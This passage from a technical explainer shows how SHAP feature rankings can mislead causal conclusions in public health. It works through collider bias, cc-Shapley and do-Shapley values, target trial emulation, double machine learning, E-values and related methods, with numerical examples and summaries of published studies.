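where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, and $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and both raise glucose, so glucose is a collider.

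Martin and Haufe explain the outcome directly, replacing $f$ with $Y$. The ordinary Shapley value of breakfast then averages two changes in the probability of diabetes, one for each order:

$$\phi(C)=\tfrac12\bigl[P(Y{=}1\mid C)-P(Y{=}1)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[P(Y{=}1\mid C,G)-P(Y{=}1\mid G)\bigr].$$

The first change is zero, since breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. The second is not. For a given breakfast, glucose averages $85+0.4C$ without diabetes and $125+0.4C$ with it. Bayes' rule gives

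$$\text{log-odds of diabetes}=0.4\,(G-0.4\,C-105)-1.73 ,$$

where −1.73 is the log-odds for a 15% probability. More carbohydrate lowers the log-odds at any given glucose level, because breakfast then explains more of the reading.

Take a reading of 129. If the breakfast is unknown, readings this high are equally likely with and without diabetes, so the probability stays at 15%. A small breakfast makes the reading suspicious, and a large one makes it unremarkable:

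| Carbohydrate | Probability of diabetes | Shapley value of breakfast | Shapley value of glucose | cc-Shapley value of breakfast | cc-Shapley value of glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 81.2% | +33.1 | +33.1 | 0 | +33.1 |
| 60 | 15.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.7% | −7.1 | −7.1 | 0 | −7.1 |

The Shapley values are in percentage points. The negative value for the largest breakfast correctly describes what a doctor learns from that breakfast. Read causally, the value would mean that eating more carbohydrate that morning protected the patient from diabetes.

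The "cc" in cc-Shapley stands for causal context. The method observes the feature of interest but sets the other features, which are its context:

$$\phi_{cc}(C)=\tfrac12\bigl[P(Y{=}1\mid C)-P(Y{=}1)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[P(Y{=}1\mid C,do(G))-P(Y{=}1\mid do(G))\bigr].$$

If a doctor could set everyone's glucose to 129, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so it could not link them. The probability of diabetes would be 15% whatever the patient had eaten, and both terms are zero. The value for glucose doesn't change, because nothing in the diagram causes breakfast, and setting breakfast gives the same probabilities as observing it. One drawback is that the values no longer add up to the change in the prediction. For the smallest breakfast they total 33.1 points, half of the actual change of 66.2.

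Causal Shapley values do not solve this problem. They still give a large breakfast a negative value because they explain the model's prediction, and the model uses breakfast to interpret the glucose reading. Asymmetric values work here if breakfast is ordered before glucose, but Martin and Haufe show that they are inconsistent in other cases. For example, if diabetes raises glucose and glucose causes thirst, thirst gets a value of zero because glucose is ordered first and already contains all the information thirst gives about diabetes.

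In a second invented example, closer to population health, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise two measures of blood sugar. When the model included body mass index and both blood sugar measures, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective. The cc-Shapley values for body mass index had the right direction, and exactly equalled the risk of diabetes at each body mass index minus the average risk, which a simple plot could show without any Shapley formula.

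Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley values on real data, using measurements of eight proteins in cells and a published diagram of how the proteins affect one another. They predicted the level of the protein PKA from the other seven. Higher levels of the protein PKC went with slightly more PKA when the other proteins were ignored. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the slightly positive association. Ordinary Shapley values were also negative for many high levels of the protein P38, and the cc-Shapley values again stayed closer to the protein's simple association with PKA. For the protein Jnk, the two methods agreed.

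This result would be expected if the ordinary values had collider bias, since several colliders connect PKC to PKA in the diagram. However, Martin and Haufe used the diagram to fit a simulation of the proteins and calculated all the values from simulated data, so the result shows what the correction does if the diagram is right. They acknowledge that a valid diagram is hard to obtain and that their assumption of no hidden confounders is usually an oversimplification. They also say that their method is currently too slow to use with many features.

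### Explaining the outcome with do-Shapley values

Because cc-Shapley observes the feature of interest, it can still give credit to a proxy. Do-Shapley values, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, set that feature too. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* defines them with

$$v(S)=E\bigl[Y\mid do(S=s)\bigr].$$

In the breakfast example, glucose and breakfast both get a Shapley value of zero because neither causes diabetes. These values are correct for prevention, though they would be useless for diagnosis.

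The postcode example shows what changes when a method explains the outcome. Deprivation raises blood pressure, the postcode score does not, and the half-and-half forest uses both. For the person with $D=1$ and $P=2$, the methods give:

| Method | Explains | Deprivation | Postcode score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | Prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | Prediction | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Prediction | 1.5 | 0.5 |
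| Causal Shapley values | Prediction | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley Flow | Prediction | 1.5 | 1 |
| cc-Shapley values | Outcome | 2 | 1 |
| do-Shapley values | Outcome | 2 | 0 |
| True effect | – | 2 | 0 |

Even with the correct diagram, every method that explains the prediction assigns the score a nonzero Shapley value because the forest uses the score, and only do-Shapley assigns it zero.

The user must supply a diagram, and $v(S)$ must be identifiable for every group of features, meaning that the diagram and the observed data together determine a single value. The diagram may include hidden confounders as long as this holds. With 20 features there are more than a million groups, but *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that checking each feature on its own is enough.

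The check fails if, for example, the survey did not measure deprivation and the diagram allows the postcode score to affect blood pressure. The data cannot separate that effect from deprivation's, so no do-Shapley value is available. SHAP would still give the score all the credit. A researcher who wrongly left deprivation out of the diagram would get a do-Shapley value, but it would be as wrong as the SHAP value.

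Even a correct do-Shapley value is a share of credit and may differ from the effect of a policy. In the example with weight, the do-Shapley value of deprivation is 1.5, the same as its causal Shapley value, because the model was perfectly accurate. But increasing deprivation from 0 to 1 raises blood pressure by 2. Shapley's formula averages this effect, the change when deprivation comes first, with the change of 1 when deprivation comes second and weight is already set. A health department planning to reduce deprivation needs the full effect of 2, because its programme would not hold anyone's weight fixed.

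## Estimating the effect of a factor that SHAP ranks highly

A health department can act on a predictive model without knowing what causes the outcome, as long as it already knows how to help the people the model identifies. If trials have shown that home visits reduce hospital readmissions, a model that predicts readmissions can help the department decide whom to visit, whether the top feature is a cause or a proxy. But the department does need to know about causes when it chooses which factor to change. If low physical activity ranks high in a model of mortality, the department can't tell from the ranking whether paying for exercise classes would save lives.

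In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz illustrate the difference with an example from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because everyone knows what umbrellas do, but deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought requires knowing whether rain dances cause rain.

Many real decisions require both a prediction and a causal estimate. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model on 250,000 emergency visits to predict which patients would test positive for a heart attack. They found that doctors tested many low-risk patients and left many high-risk patients untested. The model can help a doctor decide whom to test, since doctors know what the test is for, but it can't show which policy would improve testing across a hospital. The data suggested that rewarding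 doctors for ordering fewer tests would reduce testing of high-risk patients as well as low-risk ones.

### Does predicting an intervention require causal knowledge?

Most epidemiologists would say that predicting the outcome of an intervention requires causal knowledge. A barometer predicts storms, for example, but moving its needle does not change the weather. In *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, Broadbent and Grote (2022) accept that this view is plausible but argue against making it a rule for machine learning. They consider four possible grounds for such a rule.

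Broadbent and Grote consider four arguments that predicting the result of an intervention requires causal inference, and their verdict on all four is "Proceed with caution". The definitional argument is that any correct claim about the result of an intervention is a causal claim. They reply that this leaves open how a researcher may arrive at the claim. The metaphysical argument is that associations come from an underlying causal reality, but philosophers disagree about what causation is, and science shouldn't have to wait for them. The epistemological argument is that nobody should trust a prediction without a causal justification. Yet doctors don't fully understand anaesthetics but rely on them because the drugs have a good track record. The last argument is that looking for causes may be the most practical way to find useful interventions. Broadbent and Grote think this is a reason to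 look for causes when it helps, but not to forbid other approaches.

They also see a drawback in requiring a causal diagram. Researchers have to define the variables before drawing it, and the definitions may be poor. "Obesity" could cover several conditions with different causes. It can also both result from inactivity and lead to it, which a diagram without loops cannot easily show. A less constrained search might find better categories.

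This is a good argument against banning a kind of research, but it gives little support for acting on a SHAP ranking. The track record of anaesthetics comes from using them in operations, whereas a predictive model's track record, such as its AUROC, usually comes from predictions about people whose circumstances nobody deliberately changed. To build a track record for interventions, someone would have to intervene and compare the results, which is an experiment. Broadbent and Grote write mainly about deep learning and acknowledge that they have no example from a classic public health problem. Their main example is a hospital model of kidney injury that would have prompted doctors to observe patients more closely in 2.7% of cases, and doctors already know roughly what to do for such patients.

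Thomas Grote co-wrote both papers, and the later one says the earlier argument "sidesteps" the gap between prediction and intervention. Grote and Buchholz conclude that predictive models are most useful when the right intervention is already known, and that causal methods may be indispensable for changing a whole system. They also note that causal methods often assume no unmeasured confounding, which is hard to believe in real data. That is a fair criticism of the methods below, but reading a SHAP value as a causal effect requires the same assumption and several others.

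### From a ranking to a question

Suppose a department starts from a ranking like Yan's, in which low physical activity came near the top in the United States and England. The next step is to choose one exposure, because each needs its own analysis. Rank shouldn't be the only basis for the choice, because age usually ranks first in models of mortality and nobody can change it, while a cause that acts through a measured mediator can rank near the bottom.

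"The effect of inactivity" is too vague to estimate. Walking for half an hour a day, joining a gym and giving up a desk job may have different effects, and each needs a comparison, such as carrying on as before. Miguel Hernán and James Robins recommend describing the randomised trial that would answer the question and then imitating it with existing data, which they call target trial emulation. Researchers using this method write down who could join the trial, what each group would do, when follow-up would start, which outcome they would count and how they would compare the groups.

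The trial might enrol inactive people aged 50 to 75 who can walk unaided. One group would start walking 30 minutes a day and the other would stay inactive. The researchers would count deaths over the next ten years. In the survey data, each person's follow-up would start when they met the entry criteria and either started walking or stayed inactive.

Writing this down prevents some serious errors. For example, a researcher might compare people who kept walking for five years with everyone else, counting deaths from the start of those five years. Anyone who died in the third year could not have completed five years of walking, so the walkers would look healthier even if walking did nothing. In a trial, the groups would exist from the first day, so nobody could make that comparison.

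The survey didn't assign people to walk at random, so the researchers have to adjust for confounders. They choose these from a causal diagram:

| Variable | Role in the diagram | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Age, income and smoking at the start | Confounders | Yes |
| Heart disease before the start | Confounder, since it limits walking and raises mortality | Yes |
| Weight two years later | Mediator | No, if the aim is the total effect |
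| Hospital admission two years later | Collider of walking and undiagnosed illness | No |

Weight may affect whether someone takes up walking, so weight measured before the start can be a confounder, while weight measured later may be a result of walking. A reader can't tell which it is from a single column called "weight" in a SHAP analysis.

The grouping of redundant features in SHAP's bar chart can suggest variables to consider adjusting for. In Dillon and colleagues' subscriber simulation, it picked out the two real confounders of advertising. It cannot separate confounders from mediators, since both overlap with the exposure. When researchers are unsure which a variable is, Dillon and colleagues say adjusting is generally safer, because leaving out a confounder tends to create effects that don't exist, while adjusting for a mediator tends to hide part of a real one. That advice does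 not account for colliders. For example, adjusting for birthweight can make smoking in pregnancy look protective.

### Double machine learning

After choosing the adjustment variables, researchers could include them in an ordinary regression with the exposure. This works if the regression has the right shape, but confounders such as age often have curved effects that depend on other variables. Double machine learning uses tree ensembles to learn those shapes and a simple regression to estimate the causal effect.

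Let $A$ be the exposure, $Y$ the outcome and $W$ the adjustment variables. In its basic form, the method assumes

$$Y=\theta A+g(W)+\varepsilon,\qquad A=m(W)+\eta .$$

The functions $g$ and $m$ can have any shape, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are noise that averages zero at every value of $W$. If $W$ contains all the confounders and no mediators or colliders, $\theta$ is the effect of one more unit of the exposure. Among people with the same $W$, the average outcome is

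$$E[Y\mid W]=\theta\,m(W)+g(W).$$

Subtracting this from the first equation removes $g$:

$$Y-E[Y\mid W]=\theta\,\bigl(A-m(W)\bigr)+\varepsilon .$$

The part of the outcome that $W$ doesn't predict is therefore $\theta$ times the part of the exposure that $W$ doesn't predict, plus noise. This gives three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the exposure from $W$, and subtract its predictions from the actual exposures to get the residuals $\tilde A_i$.
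2. Train a model to predict the outcome from $W$, without the exposure, and subtract its predictions to get the residuals $\tilde Y_i$.
3. Regress the outcome residuals on the exposure residuals. The slope is the estimate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \tilde A_i\,\tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde A_i^{\,2}} .$$

The predictions for each person should come from models trained on other people, a procedure called cross-fitting. Otherwise a flexible model can overfit the data and leave misleading residuals.

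In the postcode example, deprivation $D$ raises blood pressure by 2 mm Hg per unit, and the postcode score $P$ equals $D$ plus noise. To estimate the effect of $P$, we use it as the exposure and adjust for $D$. People with $D=1$ have an average score of 1 and an average blood pressure 2 mm Hg above that of people with $D=0$. Someone with $D=1$ and a score of 2 has an exposure residual of 1, but their expected blood pressure is the same as that of anyone else with $D=1$. The estimated slope is therefore zero, which is correct because the score itself doesn't affect blood pressure.

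Small errors in the method's models also cause little bias. Suppose that both models shrink their predictions toward the average, as machine learning models often do, and predict $0.9D$ for the score and $1.8D$ for blood pressure. The estimated effect of the score is then 0.02, because the bias depends on the product of the two errors. If the researchers instead subtracted only the predicted blood pressure and regressed the remainder on the original score, the same outcome model would give an estimate of 0.1.

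Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to advertising, which SHAP had ranked among the top three features. After adjusting for the other seven features, they correctly found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85).

A P-value that high does not prove the effect is zero. In the published code, advertising spend varies by at most about 10% between customers with the same usage and upgrade date. An accurate model of spending would leave very little variation for the final regression, so the estimated effect could be imprecise. A company deciding whether to cut its advertising would want to know whether the confidence interval excludes an effect large enough to pay for the adverts.

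The method does not correct for a poor choice of adjustment variables. If $W$ included a mediator, the estimate would still leave out the part of the effect that runs through that mediator.

### When a confounder is missing

The discount example shows a more serious limit of double machine learning. Even after Dillon and colleagues adjusted for all seven other features, the method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect in the simulation was small and positive. The data did not record how much customers needed the product, so both the exposure and outcome residuals still contained information about need.

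Adjusting for a confounder that is measured with error removes only part of the confounding. If the survey in the postcode example measured deprivation with an error as large as the noise in the score, the estimated effect of the score would be 0.67 mm Hg per point, compared with 1 if the survey did not measure deprivation. Researchers could truthfully report that they adjusted for deprivation even though most of their estimated effect was due to confounding.

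Researchers can't test for unmeasured confounding directly, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value for this purpose in 2017. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} .$$

Suppose that after adjustment, 6% of inactive people and 4% of active people die, a risk ratio of 1.5 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 1.9. The E-value is

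$$1.5+\sqrt{1.5\times0.5}=2.37 .$$

To explain away the whole association, an unmeasured confounder would have to be linked to both inactivity and death by risk ratios of 2.37 each (the E-value), beyond the measured confounders. If one link is stronger, the other can be weaker. For example, an undiagnosed illness that triples mortality would need to be only twice as common among inactive people. The E-value for the lower end of the confidence interval is 1.69, so a weaker confounder could make the result statistically insignificant.

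A value of 2.37 isn't very reassuring here, because serious illness raises mortality a great deal and also stops people from exercising. But a confounder of that strength does not necessarily explain the result. Suppose the illness raises mortality from 10% to 30%, and 40% of inactive people have it, compared with 20% of active people. Mortality would then be 18% among inactive people and 14% among active people, a ratio of only 1.29. The formula describes the worst case, in which every inactive person has the illness. It covers only confounding, not selection or measurement error.

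If a plausible confounder could explain the result, the researchers need a different design. Dillon and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment where one is possible. Otherwise, researchers can sometimes use partial randomness in how people were exposed. They might compare areas before and after a programme reached some of them, or people just above and just below the age at which a screening programme begins. Another option is an instrumental variable, such as a randomly sent invitation to an exercise class, which affects the outcome only by changing the exposure.

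Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants as instruments, because people inherit them more or less at random. It can help test whether a highly ranked feature has a causal effect. For example, people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, which makes it useful for predicting them. But genetic variants that raise HDL cholesterol don't appear to prevent heart attacks, and several drugs that raised it failed to prevent them in trials.

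### Studies that rank first and test second

Some health researchers already follow a SHAP ranking with a separate analysis. In *Combining machine learning and conventional statistical approaches for risk factor discovery*, Madakkatel, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used data on 502,506 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 11,639 variables to predict deaths over seven years, and kept 193 variables that passed a SHAP cut-off and a check for high correlation. They then analysed these variables with Cox regression, a standard model of the time until an event, adjusting for baseline characteristics such as age and sex.

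Of the 193 variables, 166 (86%) were still associated with mortality after adjustment in a Cox regression. Another 19 were associated with it only before adjustment, which suggests that confounding explained those associations.

It was not a causal analysis. A shared set of baseline characteristics cannot be the right adjustment set for all 193 exposures, which range from smoking to individual diseases. The surviving exposures included people's ratings of their own health. These ratings predict death well because people often know that they are ill, but persuading people to rate their health more highly would not prolong their lives.

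Liu, Morelli and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach for breast cancer after menopause, also in UK Biobank. They used XGBoost and SHAP to select ten new predictors, and five of these, including blood urea and phosphate, had statistically significant associations in a Cox model. That model included both the new and the established predictors, so reading all its hazard ratios as effects would be the Table 2 fallacy.

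Agreement between SHAP and regression can be misleading, because the same bias can affect both. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data by integrating Bayesian regression*, analysed blood pressure and cholesterol in a multi-ethnic study in Amsterdam. Their SHAP analysis associated heavier smoking with lower blood pressure, and linear regression on the same 10,000 people showed the same association. Few doctors would interpret it as a causal effect. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a suggestion that blood pressure readings may be systematically wrong in smokers.

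Both analyses also found lower cholesterol in people with higher blood glucose. Spadaccini and colleagues note that they did not account for diabetes or its treatment. People with diabetes have high glucose, and many take drugs that lower cholesterol, so treatment could produce this association even if glucose had no effect on cholesterol.

A two-step study also loses any cause that SHAP ranks below the cut-off. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, smoking caused kidney disease but ranked last, so a cut-off would probably have removed it before the regression. Researchers should therefore include in the regression any exposures that earlier research or biology suggests are causes, whatever their SHAP rank.

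### Ranking and testing on the same data

Testing a feature on the same data used to choose it makes chance findings look real. Suppose a dataset has 20 independent features, none related to the outcome, and each has a 5% chance of passing a significance test. If a researcher tests only the feature with the strongest association, the chance that it passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Spadaccini and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 30 features, of which five affected the outcome and 25 were noise. They fitted XGBoost, took the eight features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and put them into a linear regression on the same people. Over 100 repetitions, noise features reached the regression 309 times and were statistically significant 68 times (22%). A valid test at the 5% level should give about 15 false positives.

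The simplest remedy is to rank the features in one half of the data and test them in the other half. A noise feature that ranked highly by luck then has only the usual 5% chance of passing the test. The estimate is less precise, because the test uses half as many people. Adjusting the P-values for the number of features tested is not enough by itself, because the adjustment doesn't count the features that the ranking already discarded. Cross-fitting in double machine learning doesn't solve the problem either if the researchers used all the data to choose the exposure.

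The problem is smaller in a study the size of UK Biobank, where associations as strong as those of age or smoking are very unlikely to be due to chance. It matters more in small studies and for features just above the cut-off. Splitting the data protects only against chance associations, so a proxy such as the postcode score would still be associated with blood pressure in both halves.

### Explaining who benefits more from a treatment

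SHAP can also be useful after researchers have estimated causal effects. A treatment may help some people more than others, and the average effect for people with characteristics $x$ is

$$\tau(x)=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x].$$

If a model estimates $\tau(x)$, SHAP can divide its output among the characteristics, just as it divides a predicted risk.

In the invented lung cancer model, preventing asbestos exposure lowers a smoker's risk from 24% to 10% and a non-smoker's from 4% to 2%. The benefit is 14 percentage points for smokers, 2 for non-smokers and 8 on average. In a model of that benefit, smoking has a SHAP value of +6 for smokers and −6 for non-smokers. If a city cannot remove all its asbestos at once, the larger benefit for smokers is a reason to start where more smokers are exposed.

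Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues (2025), in *Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers*, tested how well this works. They simulated patients with 20 candidate characteristics, counting each category separately, of which two changed the treatment's effect. Others affected the outcome equally with or without treatment. They estimated each patient's treatment effect in several ways, trained boosted trees to predict those estimates and ranked the characteristics by mean absolute SHAP value. The table shows how often the top-ranked characteristic truly changed the effect, for 1,000 patients and 100 repetitions:

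| How the effects were estimated | Randomised trial | Observational data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outcome models for treated and untreated patients (T-learner) | 27% | 6% |
| One outcome model with treatment as a feature (S-learner) | 98% | 63% |
| Causal forest | 28% | 15% |
| Residuals, as in double machine learning (R-learner) | 91% | 89% |
| Outcome model combined with a model of who gets treated (DR-learner) | 91% | 82% |

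The T-learner did worse on the observational data than guessing, which would succeed 10% of the time. It estimates the influence of each characteristic twice, once in each group, and the errors don't cancel. If age raises risk by 10 points in both groups but the two models estimate 11 and 9, age will seem to change the treatment's effect by 2 points. A characteristic that strongly predicts the outcome can therefore rank first even if it doesn't change the treatment's effect. With only 500 patients, no method chose correctly more than 38% of the time on the observational data.

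SHAP also produces a ranking when there is nothing to find. Svensson and colleagues analysed a synthetic dataset based on a schizophrenia trial, in which the treatment had no clear overall effect and probably did not vary much between patients in its effect. SHAP still ranked one characteristic first for every method, either years since diagnosis or the severity of certain symptoms. The T-learner's plots seemed to show clear cut-points for deciding whom to treat.

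Even a correct ranking of this kind only identifies characteristics of people who benefit more, and changing a characteristic may not change the benefit. If a treatment works better in poor neighbourhoods because people there have more untreated illness, a postcode score could rank first. The score could help target the treatment, but changing the score would not make the treatment work better. With observational data, the ranking also depends on the same assumption about unmeasured confounders as the effect estimates.

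### Measuring each variable's share of the confounding

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley's formula to divide the difference between an unadjusted comparison and an adjusted one among the measured variables. For every group of variables $S$, it calculates the treatment difference after adjusting only for $S$ and subtracts the difference after adjusting for all the measured variables. The paper calls the result the remaining bias $b(S)$. A variable's share is how much adding it to the adjustment set reduces this bias, averaged over all the orders in which the variables could be added.

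Suppose mortality is 10 percentage points higher in inactive people than in active people before any adjustment. The gap is 6 points after adjusting for age alone, 3 after adjusting for existing illness alone and 2 after adjusting for both, so the total bias is 8 points. Adjusting for age removes 4 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes after illness, so age's share is the average, 2.5 points. Adjusting for illness removes 7 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes after age, so its share is 5.5 points.

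These shares differ from ordinary SHAP values because a variable can predict death very well without confounding the comparison, if it is equally common among active and inactive people. In simulations with 17 variables, the method gave the largest shares to the five that were confounders. Brockschmidt and colleagues also used data from a randomised HIV trial, where treatment did not depend on patients' characteristics, and the shares were correctly close to zero. When they altered the data to introduce confounding, the method detected it.

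They then applied the method to hospital data on right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring very ill patients. An illness severity score was among the variables with large shares, which makes sense because severity affects both the use of the procedure and the chance of dying. The patients' identification numbers correctly had a share close to zero.

The method treats the estimate adjusted for all the measured variables as correct, so the bias is zero by definition once they are all included. It would therefore not reveal the error caused by the missing data on product need in the subscriber example, however large. If someone included a mediator by mistake, the method would count the effect hidden by adjusting for it as confounding. Brockschmidt and colleagues also warn that a share of zero does not prove that a variable is harmless, because the variable may increase the bias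 in some adjustment sets and reduce it in others. The shares are most useful for deciding which variables to measure most carefully in the next study.

### Adding uncertainty to a screen

A standard SHAP bar chart has no error bars. Many of the methods that provide them treat the fitted model as fixed, so the error bars don't reflect how much the model would change with a different sample of people. Spadaccini and colleagues developed RuleSHAP to include that uncertainty.

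RuleSHAP takes yes-or-no rules from a random forest, such as "female and over 52", and puts them into a Bayesian regression along with the original features. The regression shrinks unhelpful terms towards zero and produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients. Calculating marginal SHAP values for each set gives a range of values for each feature in each person. To avoid rules that fit only by luck, the method trains the forest on simulated outcomes drawn around an earlier forest's predictions.

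Spadaccini and colleagues added four columns of random numbers to the Amsterdam data as a check. RuleSHAP gave all four SHAP values near zero, with ranges that included zero. It also estimated that the difference in cholesterol between women and men was largest after age 52, which fits earlier evidence that women's cholesterol rises after menopause.

A range that excludes zero suggests that an association is probably not due to chance, but the association may still not be causal. Spadaccini and colleagues say that their results have no causal interpretation without further changes to the method. The lower blood pressure among heavier smokers came from this same analysis. A feature may still matter even if its range includes zero. In small simulated samples, RuleSHAP missed a feature with a U-shaped effect because the data did not support any rule strongly enough.

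The calculations are also slow. An analysis of 1,000 people took about six hours, and one of 5,000 people took almost five days, although Spadaccini and colleagues say that shorter runs would usually be enough. For a large survey, splitting the data and testing the top features in the second half is a faster way to screen out chance findings before choosing an exposure to study.
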